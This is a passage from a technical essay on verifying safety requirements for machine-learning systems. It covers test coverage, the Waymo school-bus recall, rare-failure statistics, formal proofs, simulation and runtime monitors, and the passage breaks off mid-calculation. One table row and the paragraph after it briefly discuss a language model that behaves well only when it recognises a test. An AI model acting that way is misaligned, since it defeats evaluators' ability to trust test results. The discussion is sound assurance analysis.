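The system's design is meant to compensate for the link that is still missing inside the network. Two different networks look for the sign independently. Different people built them, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the two outputs and blocks them if the networks identify different signs or place the sign in clearly different positions.

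Of the 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D, the project met 14 directly and four by testing the network instead of the final executable code. It justified the other five by citing the two-network design. Those five include the two objectives that give a conventional engineer grounds to extrapolate from test results: tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and covering the software's structure with tests.

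Two networks are better than one if they fail on different images. Dmitriev and colleagues took sensible steps to make this likely, but they did not measure how often both networks fail together. If both miss the same snow-covered sign, they agree, and the monitor may not block anything. Both were also trained on simulated images, so they could share a weakness on real ones. The monitor requires fairly little overlap between the two reported positions, 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not derive it from the hazard.

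The design also let them treat each network as a Level D component within a Level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow such a reduction just because a model is part of a larger system. An applicant with this design would probably have to justify the lower level today.

### Choosing enough cases

If each test covers little beyond its own case, the choice of cases matters more. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence on all the defined operating scenarios. One way to produce it is to divide the operational design domain into conditions, as the sign classifier's data requirements do, and test the model in each.

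Conditions also interact. A network might read signs in fog and signs at dusk but fail in fog at dusk. The classifier has six conditions with 3, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 values, so the number of complete combinations is

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

The 552 images can cover at most 43% of the 1,296 combinations, and the 48 snow images can cover at most 48 of the 324 combinations that include snow. Adding two more conditions, such as four levels of dirt on the sign and three types of camera, would multiply the total by 12, to 15,552.

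Testers can reduce the work by covering combinations of fewer conditions, such as pairs, because one image covers many of them. An image taken in Boston, in fog, at dusk counts towards fog at dusk, fog in Boston and dusk in Boston.

| What the images must cover | Combinations | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 20 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 166 | at least 16 |
| Every set of three values | 732 | at least 48 |
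| Every complete combination | 1,296 | 1,296 |

For written code, testing all pairs is often a good tradeoff, because a programmer's mistake usually involves only a few conditions. There is less reason to expect a network's errors to involve so few, because it processes every pixel together. The table also counts only one image per combination, which satisfies the coverage measure but provides almost no evidence about a failure rate. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failure-free images, so showing it separately for each of the 1,296 combinations takes 387,504.

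Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed, so an accurate coverage figure can still leave out a condition that affects the model's performance. In Sahu and Carlan's railway example, the test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud, but not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the same images, the model's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

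Their own proposal is to look for trouble deliberately. In conventional software, testers know that programmers often forget to guard against division by zero, so they try zero. Sahu and Carlan adapt this to trained models in four steps:

1. Choose a known kind of defect, such as sensitivity to weather, and a way to measure whether the test data could expose it.
2. Take the measurement and, if it falls short, collect or create more test cases.
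3. Run the model on the new cases and keep those on which it does worse.
4. Repeat with another kind of defect.

Artificial snow raised the stop-sign model's miss rate from 3.3% to 32.6%. That is useful to know before a car drives in snow, although real snow might have a different effect. Schnitzer and colleagues take a similar approach to a driverless regional train. They start from a published list of weaknesses that trained models tend to have and break each one down until it is specific enough to measure. For example, they narrow "lack of robustness" to performance in fog or heavy rain. They then set a requirement that the train's model either passes or fails.

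This is a better use of a limited number of tests than adding more ordinary images. However, a test set that keeps the hardest cases no longer represents normal use, so its miss rate is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road. Developers need a separate random sample for that. The search also depends on somebody thinking of the defect, and people who thought of fog and snow may not think of a bus that blocks half a driveway.

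### Waymo and stopped school buses

US traffic laws require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, with some exceptions for divided roads. Few safety requirements are easier to write down or to stage on a test track. But in September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off.

Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car from there. In October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles.

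The problem went beyond the unusual angle in Atlanta. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the school year began in August. The district said several happened after Waymo told it about a software fix. Waymo had installed a corrected version by 17 November, and in December it recalled the earlier software in 3,067 vehicles. The district reported further cases after 17 November, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

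Waymo has published papers on how it tests collision avoidance and decides that its cars are ready for the road. It did not publish its school-bus test cases or their results with the recall, so the public record at that point did not show why testing had failed to prevent the problem. The tests may have left out the situations that occurred in Austin, in which case premise 4 was false. Or they may have checked whether the car recognised a bus but not whether it stayed stopped until the stop arm folded away, in which case premise 2 was false. The fault may even have been in ordinary written code, which a robotaxi contains plenty of alongside its trained models.

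Nobody outside the company knew how many stopped buses its cars had encountered, so the 20 cases in Austin don't give a failure rate either. If the cars had encountered 20,000, the rate would be 0.1%, and a test with 1,000 independent encounters would have had about a 37% chance of finding no failure.

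## Requirements that no test can check

Some requirements are untestable because no feasible set of tests is enough to show that they are met. A tester can park a school bus on a test track and see whether a car waits behind it, but nobody can stage every bus on every street, or wait for a failure that happens once in a hundred million hours.

An untested requirement is not necessarily untestable. In the solar array matrix, the requirement on the safety lock had no test case, but an engineer could have written one. Other requirements are testable but expensive to test. IDx-DR's sensitivity target, for example, took a trial with 900 patients. Whether a requirement is untestable or only expensive to test depends on the money, time and tools available.

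Requirements that tests can't confirm can sometimes be verified in other ways. For example, an engineer could confirm the 40-metre braking rule for every distance by reading one line of code. A few requirements can't be verified at all, such as a requirement that a diagnostic model stay accurate for diseases that don't exist yet. Testing is still useful for many requirements it can't confirm, because a single bad result can show that the system violates them.

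### Six causes

| Cause | Example | Does rewriting make it testable? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is too vague for a pass rule | A chatbot must respond appropriately to users in distress | Yes |
| Nobody can say what the right answer is | A car must detect pedestrians | Partly |
| The requirement says "never" or "in all situations" | A chatbot must never explain how to make a nerve agent | Yes, as a limit on how often, if the limit is not too low |
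| Failures are too rare to observe | A car must leave its safe area less than 10<sup>−8</sup> times per hour | Only with a higher limit |
| The test is too dangerous | A robotaxi must stop for a child who runs into the road | Yes, with a stand-in for the child |
| The property does not show in behaviour | A language model must not be behaving well only because it recognises a test | No |

A requirement that can't be tested because its wording is vague is the easiest kind to fix. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "concretion" for replacing a vague claim with a more precise one. For example, instead of requiring the chatbot to respond "appropriately" whenever a user mentions suicide, its developers could require it to give the number of a crisis line. A tester can check the new requirement, but it omits whatever else "appropriately" covered, so a chatbot that gives the number and then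 encourages the user's despair would pass.

A requirement that something never happen is usually replaced with a maximum acceptable probability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) favours this approach because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. It suits a camera, which receives images more or less at random, better than it suits the chatbot, because somebody who wants the nerve agent recipe will keep rephrasing the question. A failure rate of one in a million random prompts gives little assurance if that person can search for a prompt that works.

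When a test is too dangerous, testers use a dummy or a simulator. They can test whether a self-driving car stops for a child-sized dummy, but the developers then need a reason to believe that the car's model treats a child the same way, and they can't find one by inspecting the network. Similarly, testers can't follow a language model's instructions for a biological weapon to find out whether they work, so experts have to judge the text instead.

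Rewriting the requirement doesn't help with the last cause. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get exactly the same test results as one that always behaves well. A requirement about behaviour in tests would leave out the difference the developers care about, which is whether the model also behaves well outside them.

### No right answer to compare with

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, called programs "non-testable" if testers have no practical way to determine the correct output. Testers call the source of the correct output an oracle. A program that calculates something nobody yet knows often has no oracle.

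The pedestrian detector is a less obvious case, because a person can look at a clear photograph and say whether it shows a pedestrian. But nobody can write down the rule, which would have to specify whether a skateboarder, a statue or a passenger with one foot out of a taxi counts. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite earlier work that calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept.

Labels made by people therefore take the place of a specification, and people are inconsistent. In one experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages. Still, if labellers would change 5% of their labels a month later, a developer can't convincingly show 99% accuracy against those labels.

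Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing a partial specification. For example, developers might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wire figure. A tester could then reject a "pedestrian" with impossible proportions, though a statue would still pass.

### Human performance as the requirement

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, avoid defining the object at all. Their requirement is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They turn this into a pass rule in five steps, using the task of deciding whether a photograph shows a car:

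1. **Choose a change** that could cause a hazard, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. They used eight.
2. **Measure its visible effect** on each image, on a scale from 0 (invisible, or an improvement) to 1. The scale comes from an existing formula that predicts how much visual information an image has lost.
3. **Test people.** About 2,000 participants saw original and altered images for 0.2 seconds each and answered "car" or "not car".
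4. **Find the threshold** at which people's accuracy drops significantly. For frost it was 0.84.
5. **Test the model** on images altered up to that threshold. Its accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals.

A second version of the requirement can be applied without knowing the correct answers. It compares the model's answers before and after the images are changed, and the share that stay the same must be at least as high as for barely altered images. This can expose problems that accuracy doesn't show. On compressed images, for example, one model ranked second of seven for maintaining its accuracy but last for giving the same answers as before.

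Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of the pass rule. The network ResNet50 scored 99.53% on clean images and 99.08% on images with added noise. Given the uncertainty in that test, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones to pass, which was impossible because its clean score was less than half a point below 100%. A rule that allowed a small stated loss of accuracy would be fairer. Other drops in accuracy were too large for the rule to explain. Changing the contrast of small, low-resolution images reduced one model's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%.

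The requirement is also relative, because it compares accuracy on altered images with accuracy on the originals. In a small example in the paper, a model passes even though it gets only one in three images right in each set. Developers therefore need to set a separate minimum accuracy, which again raises the question of whose labels to trust.

The thresholds don't transfer well between image sets either. The frost threshold was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for the low-resolution set, so a new camera may require a new experiment. The numbers also need checking before reuse, because the paper gives the brightness thresholds as 0.80 and 0.86 in its text but 0.87 for both in its table.

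A more basic limitation is that the requirement covers only what people can see. If fog hides a pedestrian from people, the model can miss the pedestrian too and still comply, even though the car could kill them. The participants also saw a still image for only a fifth of a second, so their performance is a poor estimate of how well a driver sees while watching the road continuously.

Later work has not settled what such requirements should cover. In their 2025 survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that robustness still lacked a formal definition. They also note that how much an error matters can depend on where it happens. For example, missing a speed limit sign is more dangerous on a busy highway than on an empty one. A threshold based only on what people can see does not account for that difference.

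### Failures too rare to observe

The lane-keeping car's limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour is clear, and the only problem is how long it would take to test. If failures occur at a constant rate, the test length needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the limit, as with separate trials. For this car, that is about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. A test plan that allowed one failure would take 54 years. If the developers retrained the model during the test, they would have to start again.

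A million customers who each drive for an hour a day would cover the same 300 million hours in 300 days. Their driving could provide the evidence, but only after the public has taken the risk. The limit isn't too strict, because a fleet of that size would still have three or four failures a year at a rate of exactly 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways to shorten such tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data on one program, the failure probability fell from 98% to below 0.1% per input as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a ten-hour flight, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

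Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times per hour. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a developer who assumed independence would claim a rate more than 300 times too low. Ruling this out would take as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million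 inputs, in which joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. The use of two networks in the runway sign classifier also depends on the untested assumption that they fail independently.

Faster testing can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with a failure rate at their limit would take 1.3 years on average to show a failure if it receives one input a day in use, and over a million years if it receives ten inputs a second. A model that makes one decision a day may therefore be testable to a much lower failure rate than a model that processes video.

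Simulation now makes very long tests possible for cars. A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made such tests feasible, but warn that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the oracle. For example, a simulator might leave out a situation that occurs once in ten million hours and always makes the car fail. The real failure rate would then be at least ten times the limit, and no amount of further simulation would reveal it.

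They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10<sup>−4</sup> failures per demand, that other writers have attributed to them. What a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

Rewriting a requirement of this kind means accepting a higher failure rate and relying on other safeguards for the rest. British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 ruled out assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. About 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to show that rate with 95% confidence. The plant's designers then have to provide separate safeguards and show that these don't fail on the same occasions as the software.

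### What prior evidence can add

Engineers planning a test usually know how the team worked and how similar systems performed, and ignoring this seems wasteful. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior belief with test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior belief. They represent this by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, which is itself debatable. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

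*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

The probability is one half when *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and about one chance in 100,000 of lasting another 100 million hours.

They then ask how strong a prior belief would have to be to make up the difference. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the system passes a 1,000-hour test. An observer who gives the system a 50% chance of running that long after seeing the test must have given it 46% beforehand, so the test contributed very little of the confidence.

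A good record doesn't easily justify such a belief. By a similar calculation, if a team's method worked on all ten of its previous systems, the probability that it works on the next is 11/12, or 92%. Even that figure holds only if somebody knows that the first ten systems met their limits. Mathematical proof can give stronger support, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real road.

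Engineers can seldom state a full prior belief. They might say only that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies a method called conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Of all the prior beliefs that fit the engineers' statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a more general form of the method for tests in which some failures occur.

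The following table applies the idea to the lane-keeping car. It shows how much failure-free testing the engineers need to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, assuming they already have some confidence that it is no higher than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.

| Confidence in 10<sup>−9</sup> before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
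|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 20 years |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 9.5 years |
| 94% | 2.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2.4 years |
| 95% | none | none |

Prior evidence can thus save decades of testing, but the test becomes short only when the engineers are almost sure already. They would also have to explain why they were 94% confident that a trained model fails less than once in a billion hours. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are as improbable as regulators require.

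Engineers disagree about what to do with these limits. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some think putting probabilities on design faults wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. Others argue that it was right to approve aircraft software under the standard DO-178B without a demonstration of 10<sup>−9</sup>, because nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number, and that if a calculation shows weak grounds for confidence, it is useful to know this before deployment. Their reply is persuasive, since a regulator who never sees the calculation still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

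### Whether an operator can interpret an output

Some requirements are hard to classify. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and one of the duties it covers is easy to turn into a test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking that an operator can take control at any time, which a tester can at least try at many different moments.

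It is less clear how to test whether the people overseeing a system can correctly interpret its output. Their interpretation shows in what they say and do, but there may not be an agreed right answer to compare it with. The correct interpretation of "refer this patient to a specialist" is obvious, but for "risk: 72%" the developers first have to decide what an operator should conclude.

Vague wording is the main reason that no test can check these requirements, and rewriting them mostly fixes the problem. For example, the developers could require that trained operators choose the wrong action for fewer than 5% of outputs. If 59 trained operators each saw one randomly selected output and all chose the correct action, the test would show with 95% confidence that the requirement is met.

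*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance testing will range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist could confirm that the manual explains the risk score, but only an experiment can show whether operators understand it.

An experiment doesn't fully show how people behave in ordinary work, because they pay attention when they know they are being tested. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists duties from Article 14, including enabling overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Testing this realistically would mean slipping wrong outputs into an ordinary working day and counting how many the operators catch. In a hospital that could harm patients, so developers can't test this part of the requirement in real use and would have to settle for a simulation.

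## Verifying untestable requirements indirectly

When no test can check a requirement, developers can keep it in the safety case as a claim and support it with other evidence. For example, the lane-keeping car must leave its safe area less than 10<sup>−8</sup> times per hour. The developers keep this requirement unchanged and put beneath it what they can establish, such as a proof about one part of the system and a measured failure rate for another. They then add a side claim that explains why this evidence is enough.

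The traceability matrix should link the requirement to the side claim as well as to the evidence. If it links only to a report on the lane detector's accuracy, a reader could easily think somebody had tested the requirement itself. The side claim also deserves most of an assessor's attention, because evidence can be excellent and still not support the requirement.

Bloomfield and colleagues allow only five kinds of step in a safety case, and indirect verification relies mainly on three: decomposition, substitution, and calculation or proof. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as a simulated car. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification returned to committee in October 2025, describes formal methods and simulation as complements to testing.

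The right method depends on why testing fails. Checking relations between outputs helps when nobody knows the right answer, and a monitor helps when failures are too rare to appear in testing. If a property doesn't show in the model's behaviour at all, developers need evidence from inside it.

### Splitting the requirement into testable parts

Developers can split a requirement into smaller ones, test each, and argue that together they cover the original. Kläs and colleagues do this quantitatively for their stop-sign component, which must miss no more than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. They make separate claims about the miss rate in testing, use outside the intended conditions, the warnings, and the quality of the test data. The table adds these claims one at a time to show how each changes the miss rate that the test has to confirm.

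| Added to the calculation | Limit for the miss rate in testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of inputs fall outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| A detector flags at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of inputs outside the conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The side claim is that every miss without a warning falls under one of these parts, and that the formula combines them correctly. An assessor can check the formula, but some of the inputs are harder to check. For example, the 49.5% comes from assuming that half of the cases outside the intended conditions are cars that have left Germany.

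A split can also leave something out. For example, neither half of SMIRK's braking requirement covered a shop mannequin. Dong and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving the parts from a systematic analysis. A team works through the ways each function could deviate from its purpose, then builds a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it and assigns each cause a probability. The side claim still depends on the team having thought of every important cause.

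Splitting a requirement doesn't necessarily make a very low failure rate easier to test. If any one of five causes can make the car leave its lane, and the developers divide the limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour equally among them, each cause gets a limit of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Each part takes five times as long to test as the original requirement. The parts become easier to test only if several of them have to fail together to cause danger.

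### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody tried. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network with one input and two hidden nodes to introduce their method. Its output always equals its input. One way to build such a network is this:

- The first node outputs *x* if *x* is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- The second node outputs −*x* if *x* is negative, and 0 otherwise.
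- The network outputs the first value minus the second.

The output equals *x* for every number *x*. If *x* is zero or positive, the output is *x* − 0 = *x*, and if *x* is negative, it is 0 − (−*x*) = *x*.

Many neural networks consist largely of nodes called ReLUs, which are either active or output zero. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of active and inactive nodes, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that usually avoids checking most of these combinations. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks use the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder to either report "clear of conflict" or advise a turn.

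A proof of this kind has four steps:

1. The engineers write down a property, for example that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is farther away than a certain distance.
2. They describe a violation, in this case a distant intruder combined with any other advice.
3. Reluplex searches for values of the inputs, nodes and outputs that fit both the network and the violation. It starts with values that break some of the network's rules and repairs them one by one. It considers a node's two cases separately only when repairs are not enough.
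4. If the program finds such values, they show an input on which the network fails. If it establishes that none exist, the property holds for every input in the range.

Katz and colleagues proved this property and also proved that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks of only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

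To use such a proof in a safety case, developers need a side claim that the proved properties are sufficient to meet the requirement. The properties proved for ACAS Xu are not quite sufficient, because a network that correctly advises a turn could still choose the wrong direction. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that proofs have covered selected properties of such networks, but not agreement with the intended advice in every situation.

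The gap is wider for cameras, because "an image that contains a pedestrian" is harder to write as a range of numbers than "an intruder closer than this distance". Engineers therefore often start from one photograph and try to prove that small changes to it don't alter the model's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that such proofs add little confidence for autonomous vehicles, because in practice these small changes pose very little risk. Dong and colleagues consider a yes-or-no result less useful than an estimate of how often small changes cause errors.

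Critics also argue that proof can't handle large networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that formal verification is NP-complete and therefore intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. NP-completeness means no known method is fast in every case, but many cases can still be manageable. The annual competition for verification tools now includes networks well beyond that size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmarks include the large image-recognition network VGG-16 as well as ACAS Xu. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, attempted all the benchmarks.

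A fixed limit on the number of neurons is too simple a guide to whether a neural network can be verified, because the difficulty also depends on the property and on how wide a range of inputs it covers. A verification attempt can also end without an answer, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

As part of the side claim, developers must also show that the proof applies to the network as it runs on the aircraft. Many tools produce proofs that assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in the same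 reference software. They acknowledge that rounding can still change the result in borderline cases. Developers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

### Checking relations between outputs

Suppose a lane detector reports that a car is 0.3 metres left of the lane centre, and nobody measured the true position. A tester can still mirror the image and run the detector again, which should now report 0.3 metres right. If it reports 0.1 metres right, the two distances differ by 0.2 metres, so at least one must be wrong by 0.1 metres or more.

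In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way whose effect on the right answer they know, run the system on both versions, and check that the outputs are related as they should be. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they compared models' answers before and after altering an image. For language models, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring whether answers stay stable when the question's wording or format changes.

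The method needs no labels, so testers can use many images. If 300 of 10,000 images produce a disagreement, at least 300 of the 20,000 outputs are wrong. This is only a lower limit, because some errors produce no disagreement. For example, a detector that always reports "centred" would pass the mirror test every time.

A second relation can expose a detector that always reports "centred". If the tester shifts the picture by the equivalent of 0.2 metres, the reported position should change by 0.2 metres, but this detector's output stays the same. The mirror test is still needed, because a detector whose reported positions are always 0.1 metres too far left passes the shift test but fails the mirror test.

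Some errors satisfy both relations. For example, the detector might follow a dark tar seam in the road and ignore the painted marking. When the tester flips or shifts the picture, the seam moves with it, and so does the wrong answer. The side claim would have to be that no dangerous error can satisfy all the chosen relations, which is rarely credible on its own. Developers should therefore also run a smaller labelled test, which can reveal these errors.

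### Simulating what would be too dangerous or too slow

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *System-level verification*, guidance from the University of York, expects most evidence about a complete system to come from testing, either in the real world or in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four setups:

| Setup | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated surroundings and simulated computer | Potentially cheap and repeatable; can stage accidents safely | The model's inputs may be unrealistic, and it may behave differently in the real vehicle |
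| Simulated surroundings, real computer | Also tests the hardware that runs the model | Some inputs remain artificial, and the vehicle doesn't actually move |
| Test track | Real inputs and little risk to other people | Less control, and harder to repeat |
| Real-world trials | Real inputs, including events nobody anticipated | No control over the surroundings, and more risk to other people |

To use simulation as evidence, engineers first run some scenarios both on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. They correct the simulator where it differs, repeat the comparison on new scenarios, and only then simulate the scenarios they can't stage. The side claim is that the car would behave in those scenarios as it did in the simulator.

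The comparison with track tests limits what the simulation can show. If 299 representative scenarios end the same way on the track and in the simulator, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such scenarios would end differently. Even if the simulated car meets the 10<sup>−8</sup> requirement, up to 1% of scenarios could still end differently for the real car.

The comparison also covers only scenarios the engineers can stage, but they need the simulator most for those they can't. They can still check the individual parts of a dangerous scenario. For example, a child running into the road at sunset combines a small figure, low sun and hard braking, and engineers can use a dummy on a track to test how accurately the simulator reproduces each of these. Such tests give decent support for a claim about one kind of event, but much weaker support for a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>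 per hour, which depends on every kind of event that could make the car fail. Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure, because the engineers can then try to reproduce it on a track.

### Comparing with an existing system

When nobody can say how safe a system is, developers can compare it with a way of doing the same job that people already accept. Dong and colleagues suggest a criterion called "globally at least equivalent", under which the new system must be at least as safe overall as human performance or a system without AI. The developers choose a baseline, measure it and the new system on the same cases, and set in advance how much worse the new system may be. The side claim is that the baseline is acceptably safe and that the measurements reflect safety.

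Lee and colleagues applied this approach to a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, and no definitive correct scores exist. The pilot replaced one reviewer with the language model GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a person paired with the model and 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was no worse.

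The data support this only weakly. If each case counts once and the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.5 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse. At the worse end, the pair with the model would be inconsistent about twice as often as two people. Lee and colleagues also report that 2.8% was below a preset limit of 5% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies to the inconsistency itself and doesn't specify how much worse than two people the pair with the model may be.

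Consistency is also only a proxy for good decisions. If the model shares the human reviewer's prejudices about certain bidders, the two will agree more often, but the decisions will be no fairer. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures, including having people or other AI systems try to provoke failures.

The baseline needs its own justification. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often left the baseline's safety undefined and set no numerical threshold. They consider two human reviewers a suitable baseline because government procurement policy already accepts that process. This is a fair argument for a procurement decision, where the alternative is to continue as before. It gives less support to a claim that the system is safe, since people can accept a process for years without anybody measuring its errors.

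Comparing a new system with an old one doesn't make rare failures easier to observe. To show that the new system causes no more deaths, developers still need enough use of both for deaths to occur or for their absence to be informative.

### Evidence about how the developers worked

Evidence about the development process can support a claim before anybody has tested the finished model. For a sensor that contains a trained model, Bloomfield and colleagues divide this evidence into four areas:

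- whether the algorithm suits the task
- whether the tools and computing platform are trustworthy
- whether the data are adequate
- whether competent people followed a suitable training process and got the right results

The developers collect records for each area, look for reasons to doubt them, and ask an independent reviewer to examine the records and the doubts. Their side claim is that work of this quality tends to produce models that meet the requirement.

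A sceptic can object that "tends to" is far too vague for a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup>, because a team can choose a suitable algorithm, label its data carefully and still train a model that follows tar seams. Bloomfield and colleagues use process evidence more modestly, as a source of prior belief that the developers then update with results from real and simulated trials. They call the side claim that justifies combining the two "extremely important and technically challenging". The conservative Bayesian method for the lane-keeping car is one way to combine them, but it greatly reduced testing only when the engineers were already almost certain that the failure rate was low.

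Process evidence is more useful for ruling out particular problems. For example, a record showing that no test image was also in the training data removes one reason to doubt the test result, but it can't show how the model will handle a new road.

### Adding a separate monitor

A monitor is a second component that checks the model while the system is in use and starts a safe response, such as slowing down or stopping, if it detects a problem. The developers define a region of safe operation that is simpler to check than the model's whole task. They then build the monitor, preferably from conventional code, and choose the safe response. Finally, they test the model, the monitor and the response.

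Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard that a monitor can contain. An environment guard detects unsuitable conditions such as fog. A health guard checks for signs that the model is unreliable, such as an answer that changes when the input changes slightly. A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits. None of them detects everything. For example, a behaviour guard that checks only the steering range will miss a lane detector's error if the steering stays within its normal range.

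Suppose the lane-keeping car's model makes a dangerous error 10<sup>−4</sup> times per hour, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors. The response always works. Dangerous errors then go uncorrected at a rate of

10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour.

This seems to get around the limits of testing, because each part has a much easier target than the whole. To show the model's rate with 95% confidence, the developers need about 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 cars can drive in under two weeks. To show the monitor's rate with the same confidence, the monitor must catch about 30,000 dangerous errors without missing any. If both tests succeed, the developers can be at least 90% confident in the product of the two rates, provided the tests represent real use.

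At 10<sup>−4</sup> errors per hour, the model would take 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours of ordinary driving to make the 30,000 errors needed, as long as it would take to test the original requirement. The developers therefore have to create errors, for example by feeding false lane positions into the system. The monitor might catch all of these and still miss some that the model makes on the road.

A real error may have a cause that also makes the monitor fail. If both use the same camera and low sun dazzles it, the model can lose the lane at exactly the moment when the monitor can't detect this. Suppose that happens in 1% of the model's dangerous errors, and the monitor misses only one in 10,000 of the rest. The rate becomes

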